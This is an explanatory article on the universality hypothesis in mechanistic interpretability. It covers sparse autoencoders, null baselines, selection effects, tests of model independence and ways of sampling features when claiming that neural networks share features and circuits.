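# Null baselines and selection effects in claims that neural networks share features and circuits

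## Background: what a universality claim says and how it is tested

The universality hypothesis is the proposal that neural networks trained separately on similar tasks end up with the same internal parts. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by examining the computations inside it. If the hypothesis holds, a finding about one network carries over to others; otherwise, researchers have to start again with each new model, or at least with each new family of models. Most of the evidence consists of pairs of parts from different networks, with a score for how similar the two parts are. Such pairs are easy to find, but it is hard to estimate how many would appear even if the hypothesis were false.

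### Features, circuits and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, one per neuron. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in this space. The further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A vision network may have a direction for curved edges, and a language model may have one for Arabic script. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation, such as detecting circles by combining the outputs of curve detectors.

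Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so comparing the features of two networks takes more than comparing their neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

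The usual explanation for neurons with mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. The overlaps seldom do much harm because few features are present in any one input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with mixed responses can also arise in a network that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

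### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition makes neurons poor units for comparison, so most recent work compares the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a secondary network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

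Each of the m entries in the dictionary is a latent, and b is a constant offset. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. To compute fᵢ(x), the strength with which latent i fires, the SAE takes the dot product of the encoder vector and x, adds a bias, and sets any negative result to zero. The decoder vector dᵢ is the direction that the latent contributes to the sum. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of x and penalises the total of the f values, so nearly all of them are zero for any given input. A dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions could reproduce x in infinitely many ways, so without this sparsity penalty there would be little reason to expect any single entry to mean something.

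Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The layer they studied had 512 neurons. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The latents were much easier to interpret than the neurons. One fired on Arabic script and another on base64, which encodes binary data as letters and digits.

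Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is a product of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and may not correspond to a feature of the underlying network. The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In one study, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

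### The hypothesis as first stated

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks, the third of which was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The idea had already circulated as "convergent learning", and few people doubted it for the first layer of vision networks, where detectors for oriented stripes almost always appear. Olah and colleagues extended it to deeper layers and to the connections between them.

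Their evidence came from two kinds of unit. Curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries, each at its own orientation, and together they cover all orientations. High-low frequency detectors respond where fine texture on one side meets smooth texture on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team showed both kinds in four vision networks with different architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reported that a couple of such low-level features formed in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet.

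They labelled all three claims speculative, called the evidence for universality "anecdotal", and wrote that it had led them to "suspect" the hypothesis was likely true. They left open whether these low-level features were the exception or the rule. Most of their careful analysis was of one network, InceptionV1. They gave seven separate arguments about its curve detectors, including tests on synthetic images and a version of the circuit with weights set by hand, while for the other networks they mainly reported that such units appear.

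They also said that a proper test would characterise several features, show that those same features form in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation alone would not be enough. In their example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on largely the same photographs, though they are importantly different features.

### Weak and strong universality

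The terms weak and strong universality are common, but papers define them differently. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) defines strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. It defines weak universality as the claim that networks share underlying principles, but each implements them through somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

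They tested both on a task with a known list of possible features. A mathematical group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. Addition on a clock face is one example, and the reorderings of five objects are another. Small networks received two elements and had to output the combination. They trained networks of two architectures on seven groups with four random seeds each (a seed fixes the random starting weights), then interpreted the weights and deleted parts of the networks to check the interpretation. Every network used the same algorithm, which turned the elements into matrices, multiplied them and read the answer off the product.

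Each group has a fixed list of matrix families that can play this role, and the networks differed in which ones they learned. The group of reorderings of five objects has six non-trivial families. Across 50 seeds, the networks most often learned two particular families, sometimes learned more, and never learned the sixth. The paper presents this as compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. The result is unusually clean because the possible features were known in advance, which is not the case for large language models.

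Other authors define weak and strong universality differently. Barez and colleagues use "weak universality" to mean that networks converge on the same algorithms or patterns of computation, and "strong universality" to mean that their internal representations converge on a shared canonical form. They judge the weak version supported and the strong one less so, since its evidence rests mostly on similarity measures whose results have proved fragile. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Bereska and Gavves reserve "strong" for the view that all models necessarily converge on some fundamental computational primitives, and use "weak" for features that depend on task, data and architecture. So if two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, learned identical features, Chughtai and colleagues would count that towards strong universality, while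 Bereska and Gavves could count it as weak.

### Four claims that go by one name

Authors use "universality" for four different claims that require different evidence, so it is useful to ask exactly what an author claims recurs across networks.

The most modest universality claim is that some features recur. *Zoom In* makes a claim of this kind about curve detectors, and *What, Where, and How* (2026) cites another, about individual neurons that reappear across training runs of the language model GPT-2. One well-established case makes the claim true, however many other features fail to recur, so the claim implies nothing about the typical feature. To establish a case, an author has to show that the units are the same feature and that the resemblance would not have appeared if they were not.

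Claiming that a given share of features recurs, such as most or 60% of them, is a much bigger commitment than claiming that some do. It requires a full list of the units that entered the search, a threshold for what counts as a match, and a count of the failures. Bricken and colleagues came close to meeting these requirements when they compared two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. For each latent in the first, they found the closest latent in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, so half the latents had a partner at least that close. The same comparison between neurons gave a median of 0.46. The neuron figure is helpful, but it does not show what correlation would arise by chance, since the neurons are products of training too. Bricken and colleagues called this setting, with identical architecture and data, "the most minimal version of universality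 one could hope for".

A third group of claims concerns geometry. Two networks may place their features along different directions while keeping the relations between features intact. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) states that two networks have learned the same features if a single rotation aligns the feature directions of one with those of the other. The same rotation must work for every feature, because any direction can be rotated onto any other, so allowing a separate rotation for each feature would make the claim true of any two sets of features.

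Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired latents from the SAEs of two models, then measured how well the two sets of decoder directions line up after allowing for linear transformations. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, both Google language models, the score was 0.70, against 0.009 when they paired latents at random. The result applies only to the pairs left after filtering, typically about a fifth. They also found that pairs with a fairly high average correlation, around 0.6, could still score as low as 0.03 on geometry, so evidence that a stated share of features match does not show that their geometry matches.

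Similar geometry also does not guarantee similar behaviour. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studied image classifiers trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar internal representations but agreed less often on what a picture showed. On two smaller datasets, representations of ordinary images did not reliably become more similar as robustness increased. The paper claims only "partial universality" in specific settings.

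The last claim is that the same circuit does the same job in different networks. It requires evidence that the components match, that the connections between them match, and that the circuit causes the behaviour in each network. Researchers disagree about such claims even for modular addition, the kind of addition done on a clock face. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) contests an earlier finding that networks trained on identical data learned entirely different circuits for this task.

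### The usual test

The test is mostly the same for every universality claim. The researcher first collects the units to be matched, which may be neurons, latents, attention heads (the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text) or whole subspaces. Two SAEs come with no prior correspondence between their latents, so the pairing has to come from the data. The researcher runs the same text through both networks and records how strongly every unit fires on every token (a word or a fragment of one). Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens for their smallest models.

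Each pair of units then gets a similarity score, usually the correlation between their activations. Another option is to compare the units' effects on the output, meaning which next tokens they make more likely. The two scores can disagree. Bricken and colleagues found a pair of latents, one in each network, that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations correlated at 0.98, but their effects on the output correlated negatively. Both latents strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and the disagreement came from small effects on implausible tokens. When the team weighted the effects by the tokens that actually followed, the two scores agreed well, so they kept activation correlation, which is simpler.

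The third step is to find the best match for each unit in the first network, which is the highest-scoring unit in the second. Most of the problems arise here, because a best match always exists, whether or not the networks share anything.

### Null baselines, selection effects and false matches

Suppose a friend claims that two sisters, Ana and Ruth, have the same taste in books. He matches each book on Ana's shelf with the most similar one on Ruth's and finds that the pairs are strikingly alike. But the pairs would be fairly alike for any two people with full shelves. To measure how alike, he can repeat the matching with a stranger's shelf in place of Ruth's. The similarity he gets is the null baseline: what the same procedure yields when there is no shared learned structure of the kind claimed. Only similarity above this baseline is evidence that the sisters share a taste. Random books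 from a warehouse would set a low baseline. If the claim is about the sisters and not their generation, a fairer comparison is a neighbour of Ruth's age who uses the same bookshop.

Suppose he brings only the ten best pairs to dinner, or searched only the cookery books, which almost everybody owns. Each pair is a real match, but the guests learn almost nothing about the two shelves. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the way examples are chosen is related to the result. The guests need the denominator, which is the number of Ana's books included in the search.

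False matches between networks have five sources: chance, selection, architecture, the inputs and the measuring tool. Chance matches become more likely as the number of candidates grows. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Lan and colleagues used for their smallest models had 32,768 latents each, and the best of 32,768 scores can be fairly high even if none of the candidates is related to the unit in question. Selection occurs when researchers choose which units to examine, for instance those already famous from another network, and again when they choose which pairs to keep. Architecture can make networks similar before any training. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of older vision networks, slides small filters across the whole image, so its units react to local patterns whatever the weights are.

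Features in two networks can match because the networks received the same inputs. In the Pile, the text collection on which Bricken and colleagues trained both transformers, at least one token in 10,000 is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal in a citation, such as "pone". Any two units that fire only on "pone" will correlate almost perfectly, regardless of why they fire. Matches can also come from applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to both networks, since the method may impose similar categories on each. Bricken and colleagues argued that recurrence across networks suggests the latents are more than artefacts of the method, but added that if the latents do come from the method, they do so in some consistent way. A consistent artefact of this kind would also produce matches between networks.

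## Choose networks that count as independent samples

The choice of networks limits what a test of universality can show. Bricken and colleagues found many of the same features in two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. Those features therefore do not depend on the seed, but they may depend on the training text or the architecture, which were the same for both networks.

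Language models commonly differ in six respects: the random seed, the order of the training text, the text itself, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), the architecture and the developer. A universality claim covers only the respects in which the compared networks differed, and it is worth checking that they did differ. PolyPythia, a public set of small language models, lets researchers vary the starting weights and the data order separately. Its "weight-seed" models were meant to differ in their starting weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the released models did not use different initialisation seeds and had to train replacements.

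### A claim that weakened on other datasets

In 2022 Jones and colleagues claimed that image classifiers trained to be robust to malicious changes in their inputs learn similar representations "regardless of exact training conditions", by which they meant architecture, starting weights and learning settings. All their experiments used ImageNet, so the dataset never varied.

Klabunde and colleagues extended the comparison to two smaller datasets, ImageNet100 (100 of ImageNet's classes) and CIFAR-10 (low-resolution pictures in ten classes). They scored similarity in four ways, because a key part of the original evidence came from a single measure with known weaknesses. They confirmed the rise in similarity on ImageNet, but on the smaller datasets it appeared reliably in only one of the four scores, the one that measures whether two networks place the same pictures close together. Overall similarity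 was high for ImageNet100 but not for CIFAR-10.

One version of the claim, which compares networks on altered pictures, held up. The team made each altered picture by changing an unrelated picture until a given network represented it almost identically to a target picture. The altered picture then contains only those properties of the target that this network uses, so a second network that relies on other properties will represent it differently. On these pictures, more robust networks had more similar representations in all three datasets.

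The dataset may not be the only reason for the differences. Klabunde and colleagues used ImageNet networks trained by another group but trained most of the others themselves, so the training set-up changed along with the dataset.

### What each kind of comparison can show

Comparing copies of one model trained from different seeds shows whether the architecture, data and training settings are enough to determine the features. If the features differ across seeds, they are not universal. Chughtai and colleagues could reject strong universality because their networks learned different matrix families across seeds. Matching features would leave open whether a different architecture, dataset or training setup would produce other features.

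A fine-tuned model starts from a base model's weights and is trained further, usually on a narrower task. The two models may therefore share a feature only because the fine-tuned model inherited it. Comparing them shows which features survive fine-tuning. Traces of the base model can remain in the weights even after long further training. Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Meta's Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could still detect the descent from Llemma's weights with near certainty.

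A developer may train each new version of a model separately or make it from parts of an earlier one. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that Llama 3.1-70B shared starting weights with Llama 2-70B. But they identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make Llama 3.2-3B, so a feature found in both of those models is no evidence of convergence. Versions that start from fresh weights may still share much of their training data.

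Models from different developers can be related too. The same tests confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2-70B. A different architecture doesn't guarantee independence either. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a hybrid design, but some of its layers come from Mistral-7B.

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. A feature match between the two can show that imitation transfers the feature, but not that the student would have learned it without the teacher.

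The most varied comparison usually available is between models from different developers that were trained on overlapping web text. A match between them is evidence that a feature survives changes of seed, architecture and developer, but not that it would survive a change of training text. Such models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. On the first set, a shared developer and a shared architecture each added about seven percentage points to the rate of agreement. More accurate models agreed more often, even when developer and architecture differed.

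Random choice is a weak baseline, because almost everyone finds some wrong answers plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a stricter one. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. This baseline subtracts whatever all 38 models have in common, so it suits testing whether two models are more alike than models usually are. But it would hide a similarity that all models share, which is what a universality claim is about.

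### Testing whether two models have a common origin

Since labels are a poor guide, several groups have built statistical tests. The main test in Zhu and colleagues' paper uses the fact that the order of the neurons within a layer is an accident of the random starting weights. For a given layer in two models of the same architecture, it works as follows:

1. Compute the similarity between the weights of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
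2. Find the one-to-one pairing of neurons with the highest total similarity.
3. Check whether the paired neurons sit at the same positions. If one model descends from the other, neuron 17 will mostly pair with neuron 17. If the models began from separate random weights, the pairing will look like a random shuffle.
4. Convert the agreement in positions into a p-value (the probability of agreement at least this close if the models are independent), and combine the p-values across layers.

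Two independently trained networks could share every feature and still pass the test as independent, because it depends only on neuron positions. The test can therefore rule out shared starting weights without assuming anything about universality. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. It gave no false alarm on a control pair trained on the same data with different starting weights and data order. Reordering a model's neurons after fine-tuning can defeat this version. A second version withstands reordering and works across architectures, but it doesn't give exact p-values.

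Comparing outputs is less reliable. In the same study, the outputs of Code Llama and its parent, Llama 2, differed more than those of two models trained separately. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, also found that separately trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Their test uses only a model's outputs, but looks for a trace of one training run. Language models memorize recent training examples better than early ones, so a model's descendant will tend to assign higher probability to text from late in its ancestor's training. If the developer shuffled the text at random, an unrelated model will show no such trend. The test gave a p-value of at most about one in a hundred million for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models.

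Passing these tests doesn't establish as much independence as a universality claim needs. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, so two models trained on identical text count as independent, and so do a student model and the teacher it was distilled from. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test would also count a separately trained model as independent if it saw the same text in a different order. *Stemma* (2026), a later test of descent, explicitly classes models as unrelated even if their architecture and training are similar. Researchers can use such tests to exclude pairs with shared weights, but they need documentation to establish how much the remaining pairs have in common.

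### How much shared starting weights matter

Some evidence on this comes from subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for an animal, had it write number sequences, removed any reference to the animal, and trained a student on the numbers. The student acquired the preference, but they found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights.

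*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the trait passes only if the two models share the internal structures that turn a preference into slightly different numbers. If training on similar data does not produce those structures, the models can share them only by starting out nearly the same. Consistent with this, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model with extra training in counting letters passed some of the skill to a student built from the same base model. A student built from a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

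Tang and colleagues tested the idea in more detail, using small models that share some parts of their history but not others. They counted how many students named the teacher's animal with higher probability than every control student did, and measured by how many percentage points these students exceeded their own controls.

| Teacher and student share | Pythia: students above every control | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: students above every control | OLMo: median gain |
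|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

In the table, "data" means the order of the text for the Pythia models, which all learned from the same collection, and the collection itself for the OLMo models. Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every row, so it does not require shared starting weights. Shared starting weights still made a large difference in Pythia, but in OLMo a shared text collection mattered more.

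The effects between different models were small, and Tang and colleagues detected them over thousands of runs, which may be why smaller experiments found nothing. These effects do not prove that the models share deep structure. In Pythia, new number sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared kept 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. The cross-architecture pairs had similar tokenizers, so the experiment does not show whether the effects survive a change of tokenizer. For a test of universality, the safest course is to use networks with different starting weights and to treat networks with the same starting weights as related, not independent. The same precaution applies to the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on them.

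### Nine networks give 36 pairs, but only nine samples

Most universality studies report a score for each pair of networks, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of networks. Nine seeds give 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. If one seed has an unusual training run, it lowers the scores of all eight pairs that include it, which is more than a fifth of the data. The 21 Llama-style models above gave 210 pairs, but they belonged to only six families, each with its own starting weights.

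Tieman and Markou give the arithmetic. Suppose the score of a pair is an overall average, plus a contribution from each of the two networks, plus noise peculiar to the pair. Let the network contributions have variance A and the pair noise variance E. With M networks, the variance of the average score is

4A/M + E/(number of pairs).

Extra pairs shrink only the second term. With nine networks and A = E = 1, the variance is 4/9 + 1/36, or about 0.47. Treating the 36 pairs as separate samples would give 3/36, or about 0.08, and a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be. In Tieman and Markou's data, 38 models gave 703 pairs, and differences between models accounted for more than half of the variation in the scores.

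The remedy is to resample networks instead of pairs:

1. Draw nine networks from the nine at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Form every pair among the networks drawn, but leave out any pair of a network with itself.
3. Recompute the whole statistic on those pairs, including any adjustments.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

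Tieman and Markou tested the method in 300 simulations with no true effect, and the interval wrongly excluded zero in 3% of them, close to the intended 5%. They had 38 models, though, and an interval from nine models will be rougher. If some of the networks are related, the researcher should draw whole families rather than individual networks.

This interval assumes that the inputs are fixed. To generalise to new inputs as well as new networks, she has to resample both. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) describes a corrected method that resamples test subjects and stimuli together, which correspond to networks and inputs here. In its simulations with deep networks, results varied more across stimuli than across subjects, so adding only networks would have left much of the uncertainty.

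### Effective sample size

Resampling still assumes that the networks, or families, are separate draws from the population that the claim is about. When they are correlated, the sample is smaller than it looks. If any two of n networks have correlation r in the quantity under study, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. For n independent values, this is the variance of one value divided by n, and a correlation of r between them multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r. Ten networks with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2 independent networks. Adding more networks of the same kind hardly helps, since a hundred would count as just under 1.25 and the count can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.25.

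The correlation r between two seeds of the same recipe depends on the claim. Suppose the variance in the share of matching features is four times as large between recipes as between seeds of one recipe. For a claim about networks in general, r is then 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. For a claim about that recipe alone, differences between recipes do not matter, so r is zero and ten seeds count as ten independent samples. A study of a single recipe cannot estimate r for the general claim, because it has no differences between recipes to measure.

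This affects which networks a researcher should train if she can train only ten. With r = 0.8, ten seeds of one recipe count as about 1.2 independent networks. Two seeds from each of five recipes count as 10 / 1.8, or about 5.6, and also let her estimate r. One seed from each of ten recipes counts as ten, but does not show how much the seed matters.

### Is universality within one recipe enough?

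A researcher may not need a claim about networks in general. If features recur across training runs of one recipe, an explanation worked out on one run will hold for the next. Features that survive fine-tuning are also useful, because many models descend from a few base models. Over half of the 21 models that Zhu and colleagues tested came from Llama 2. For someone who wants to monitor those descendants, shared features are equally useful whether the models inherited them or learned them independently.

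When Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each robust ImageNet network with a newly trained one, the networks agreed on more pictures, although the new layers were less accurate. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the original final layers, while the representations beneath them were similar. The researchers conclude that networks probably have universal and non-universal parts. The universal parts would be worth studying in any network, and the non-universal parts only in models that are important in themselves.

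I think the reply is right about the practical value, but it does not justify the broader claim. Features that recur across networks trained with one recipe could be products of that recipe, so they give little reason to expect the same features in a new developer's model, or in the same developer's next model if the recipe changes. A study of ten seeds has a full sample of ten if its claim is limited to a named recipe.

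## Choose which features to look for

Researchers usually take a feature that someone has already described in one network and look for it in others. Over time, the list of universal features fills with ones that were easy to notice. This is the streetlight effect, named after a joke about a man who loses his keys in the dark and searches under a street lamp because the light is better there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the phrase "streetlight interpretability" for the same habit in work on circuits, where researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, and have had less success with arbitrary circuits.

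### Where the best-known examples came from

Curve detectors were a convenient choice. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Curve Detectors* that curves are a modest step beyond the first-layer stripe detectors that the field already accepted. Artificial curves are also simple to draw, and the units sit only a couple of layers from the input, so the team could trace every connection back to the image. Published figures had shown signs of such units since 2013, and neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals. An easy case suited the team because they wanted to persuade sceptics that at least one meaningful feature exists. But as a result, one of the first features claimed to be universal was one people expected to find.

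High-low frequency detectors are a partial exception. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, unexpectedly found fifteen of these neurons in one layer while working systematically through the early layers of InceptionV1. They then found similar neurons in three other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and showed each beside its most similar counterpart in InceptionV1. The original discovery was open-ended, but the search in the other networks started from the InceptionV1 list, which could not include a feature that was common in AlexNet but absent from InceptionV1.

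They concluded that these detectors "seem to be the rule", meaning that most networks have them. That does not settle whether most features recur in this way, a question Olah and colleagues had left open.

Among these early studies, the systematic work on InceptionV1 came closest to a full list of features. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families. The project grew out of Olah's wish to spend at least a little time on every neuron. But the team chose the early layers partly because they are "particularly easy to study", and it gave some neurons a whole article and many others a few minutes. Many neurons in the fifth layer have no simple description. Some seem to be on the way to detecting animal body parts but respond to many other things. Nobody can look for such a neuron in another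 network without a description of it.

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A appears again. Researchers at Anthropic first noticed induction heads in two-layer transformers that contained only attention heads, which were simple enough to analyse almost completely. The definition was loose at first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with a test that works on any transformer. The researchers fed the model a random sequence of tokens, repeated the sequence, and checked whether a head raised the probability of the token that had come next the first time. Random tokens rule out heads that only guess a plausible next word.

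With this test, the researchers could study 34 transformers of many sizes, so the evidence that induction heads recur is good. It provides little evidence about other kinds of head. The first models they studied had fewer than three layers and no layers of neurons, so they could not have found a kind of head there that needs three layers or neurons.

The circles of weekdays and months came from a broader search. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions into clusters. They then examined the activations that each cluster could reconstruct, either with automatic tests or by checking plots for known structures such as circles, which small networks trained on modular addition use. They found days and months arranged in circular order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and years of the twentieth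 century in GPT-2 as well. Lan and colleagues later cited the circle of months, which also appears in Llama 3 8B, among their reasons for studying whether models share geometry. A cluster with an unfamiliar shape might recur in as many models, but someone looking for circles would be more likely to overlook it.

Looking for a known shape can also carry a mistaken description from one network to the next. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. As in earlier work, they averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. This always produces a continuous ring, whether or not the points between two days mean anything. When they moved an early-layer activation around the ring at a steady speed, the model's output hardly changed near each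 weekday and changed quickly in between. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did.

These figures come from Llama. The sevenfold pattern of sensitivity appeared in all three models, though in GPT-2 XL mainly for movement along the ring. The circular arrangement recurs across these models, but the continuous scale of time that Engels and colleagues inferred from it probably does not.

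Automatic methods can have the same bias if they work from a fixed list of concepts. Network Dissection, for example, labels each unit in a vision network with the concept on its list that correlates best with the unit. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues saw that it had weakly matched many apparent curve and boundary detectors in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 to something else, often an object that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. One unit labelled as a cat detector seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. A universality study that uses such a list can only find recurrence among concepts that someone thought to include.

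### Why the features people notice may recur more often

People usually learn what a unit does by looking at inputs on which it fires, so they see more of the units that fire often. The curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues studied most closely fires in 11% of cases. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 74% chance of never firing in a sample of 30,000 tokens, about the size that Lan and colleagues used for their smallest models. Among the units that do fire, people tend to remember and publish the ones they can name.

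Features that are common in the training data or easy to describe may also be more likely to recur across networks. A common pattern gives every network many chances to learn it, and a property that a person can state in a few words may also be simple for a network to represent. SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds provide some evidence for this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that latents shared by more seeds were easier to interpret on average. They also found that the most frequent latents tended to be shared and the rarest tended not to be, with many exceptions.

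Suppose a network has 1,000 features, of which 100 are easy to interpret. Of those 100, 80 recur in a second network. Of the other 900, only 135 (15%) do. Overall, 215 of the 1,000 features recur, or 21.5%. A study that looks only at the interpretable features would report 80%, nearly four times the true share, even though every match it found was genuine.

In general, if a fraction p of the features are easy to interpret, a fraction a of those recur and a fraction b of the rest recur, the true share is

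p·a + (1 − p)·b.

A study of the interpretable features measures a, and it may also estimate p, but it gives no information about b. If p = 10% and a = 80%, the true share could be anything from 8% (if b is 0%) to 98% (if b is 100%). Studying more interpretable features makes the estimate of a more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

### How to draw the sample

The first remedy is to draw units at random from every neuron in the layer or every latent in the dictionary, including those that never fire. The researcher keeps every unit drawn, even those she cannot interpret, because dropping any, even after the matching, would bring the bias back. Hard-to-interpret units add little work, since matching by activation correlation does not require anyone to understand them. In the example above, 200 random features would give an estimate centred on the correct figure of 21.5%, with a margin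 of about six percentage points either way. A large study of interpretable features could be far more precise, but its estimate would be centred on the wrong number.

A full list of a network's units can still miss some of its features. The curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 leave gaps in the range of orientations they cover. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the same network contain latents that respond to curves in those gaps. A random sample of neurons could not have included these features, so the claim should name the kind of unit the researcher sampled.

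A researcher comparing two networks should discover features in each one separately and then search for matches in both directions. If one person catalogues network A and another catalogues network B without seeing the first list, features that exist only in B can appear. The two directions can also give very different answers. If A has 1,000 features, B has 4,000, and 800 of them pair up one to one, then 80% of A's features recur in B but only 20% of B's recur in A. Lan and colleagues started from the smaller model in each pair and checked that starting from the larger one gave similar results, but their check covered only the geometry of the matched pairs. A study that reports the share of features that recur should report both percentages.

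If people label the units, they should not know which network each unit came from. An annotator who has just seen a curve detector in network A will be inclined to call an ambiguous unit in network B a curve detector too. Cammarata did something similar when he labelled more than 800 images as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. His labels agreed well with the neuron's activations. But the neuron had fired on many images he marked as unrelated, and further analysis showed that many of these contained faint curves. If he had known that the neuron fired, he would probably have seen those curves, but he might also have seen some that weren't there.

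To hide which network a unit comes from, the researcher can shuffle units from both networks into one queue and remove names and layer numbers. For language models, she should also show plain text without token boundaries, since the boundaries can reveal the model. Including some units twice lets her measure how consistent the labels are.

The last remedy is to stratify by frequency, which means dividing the units into groups by how often they fire and sampling each group separately. Frequent units are often a small part of the dictionary, so a simple random sample may contain hardly any. In this invented example, the researcher draws 100 latents from each of three groups:

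| How often the latent fires | Share of the dictionary | Share of the sample that recurs | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 2% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Sometimes | 18% | 50% | 9 points |
| Rarely | 80% | 10% | 8 points |

The overall share is the sum of the last column, 18.8%. An unweighted average of the three groups would give 50%. This design estimates the overall share slightly less precisely than a simple random sample of 300 would, with a margin of about 5 points instead of 4.4. But the simple sample would include only about six frequent latents, too few to show that they recur so much more often than the rest. A researcher who cares more about what the network does most of the time could weight each latent by how often it fires, as long as she says so, since that answers a different question.

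She can stratify by ease of interpretation in the same way. For vision models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used people's responses in a large study to measure how interpretable individual units are, and the results are available as a dataset. Data like this would let her measure both a and b in the formula above, not only a.

### What a targeted search can support

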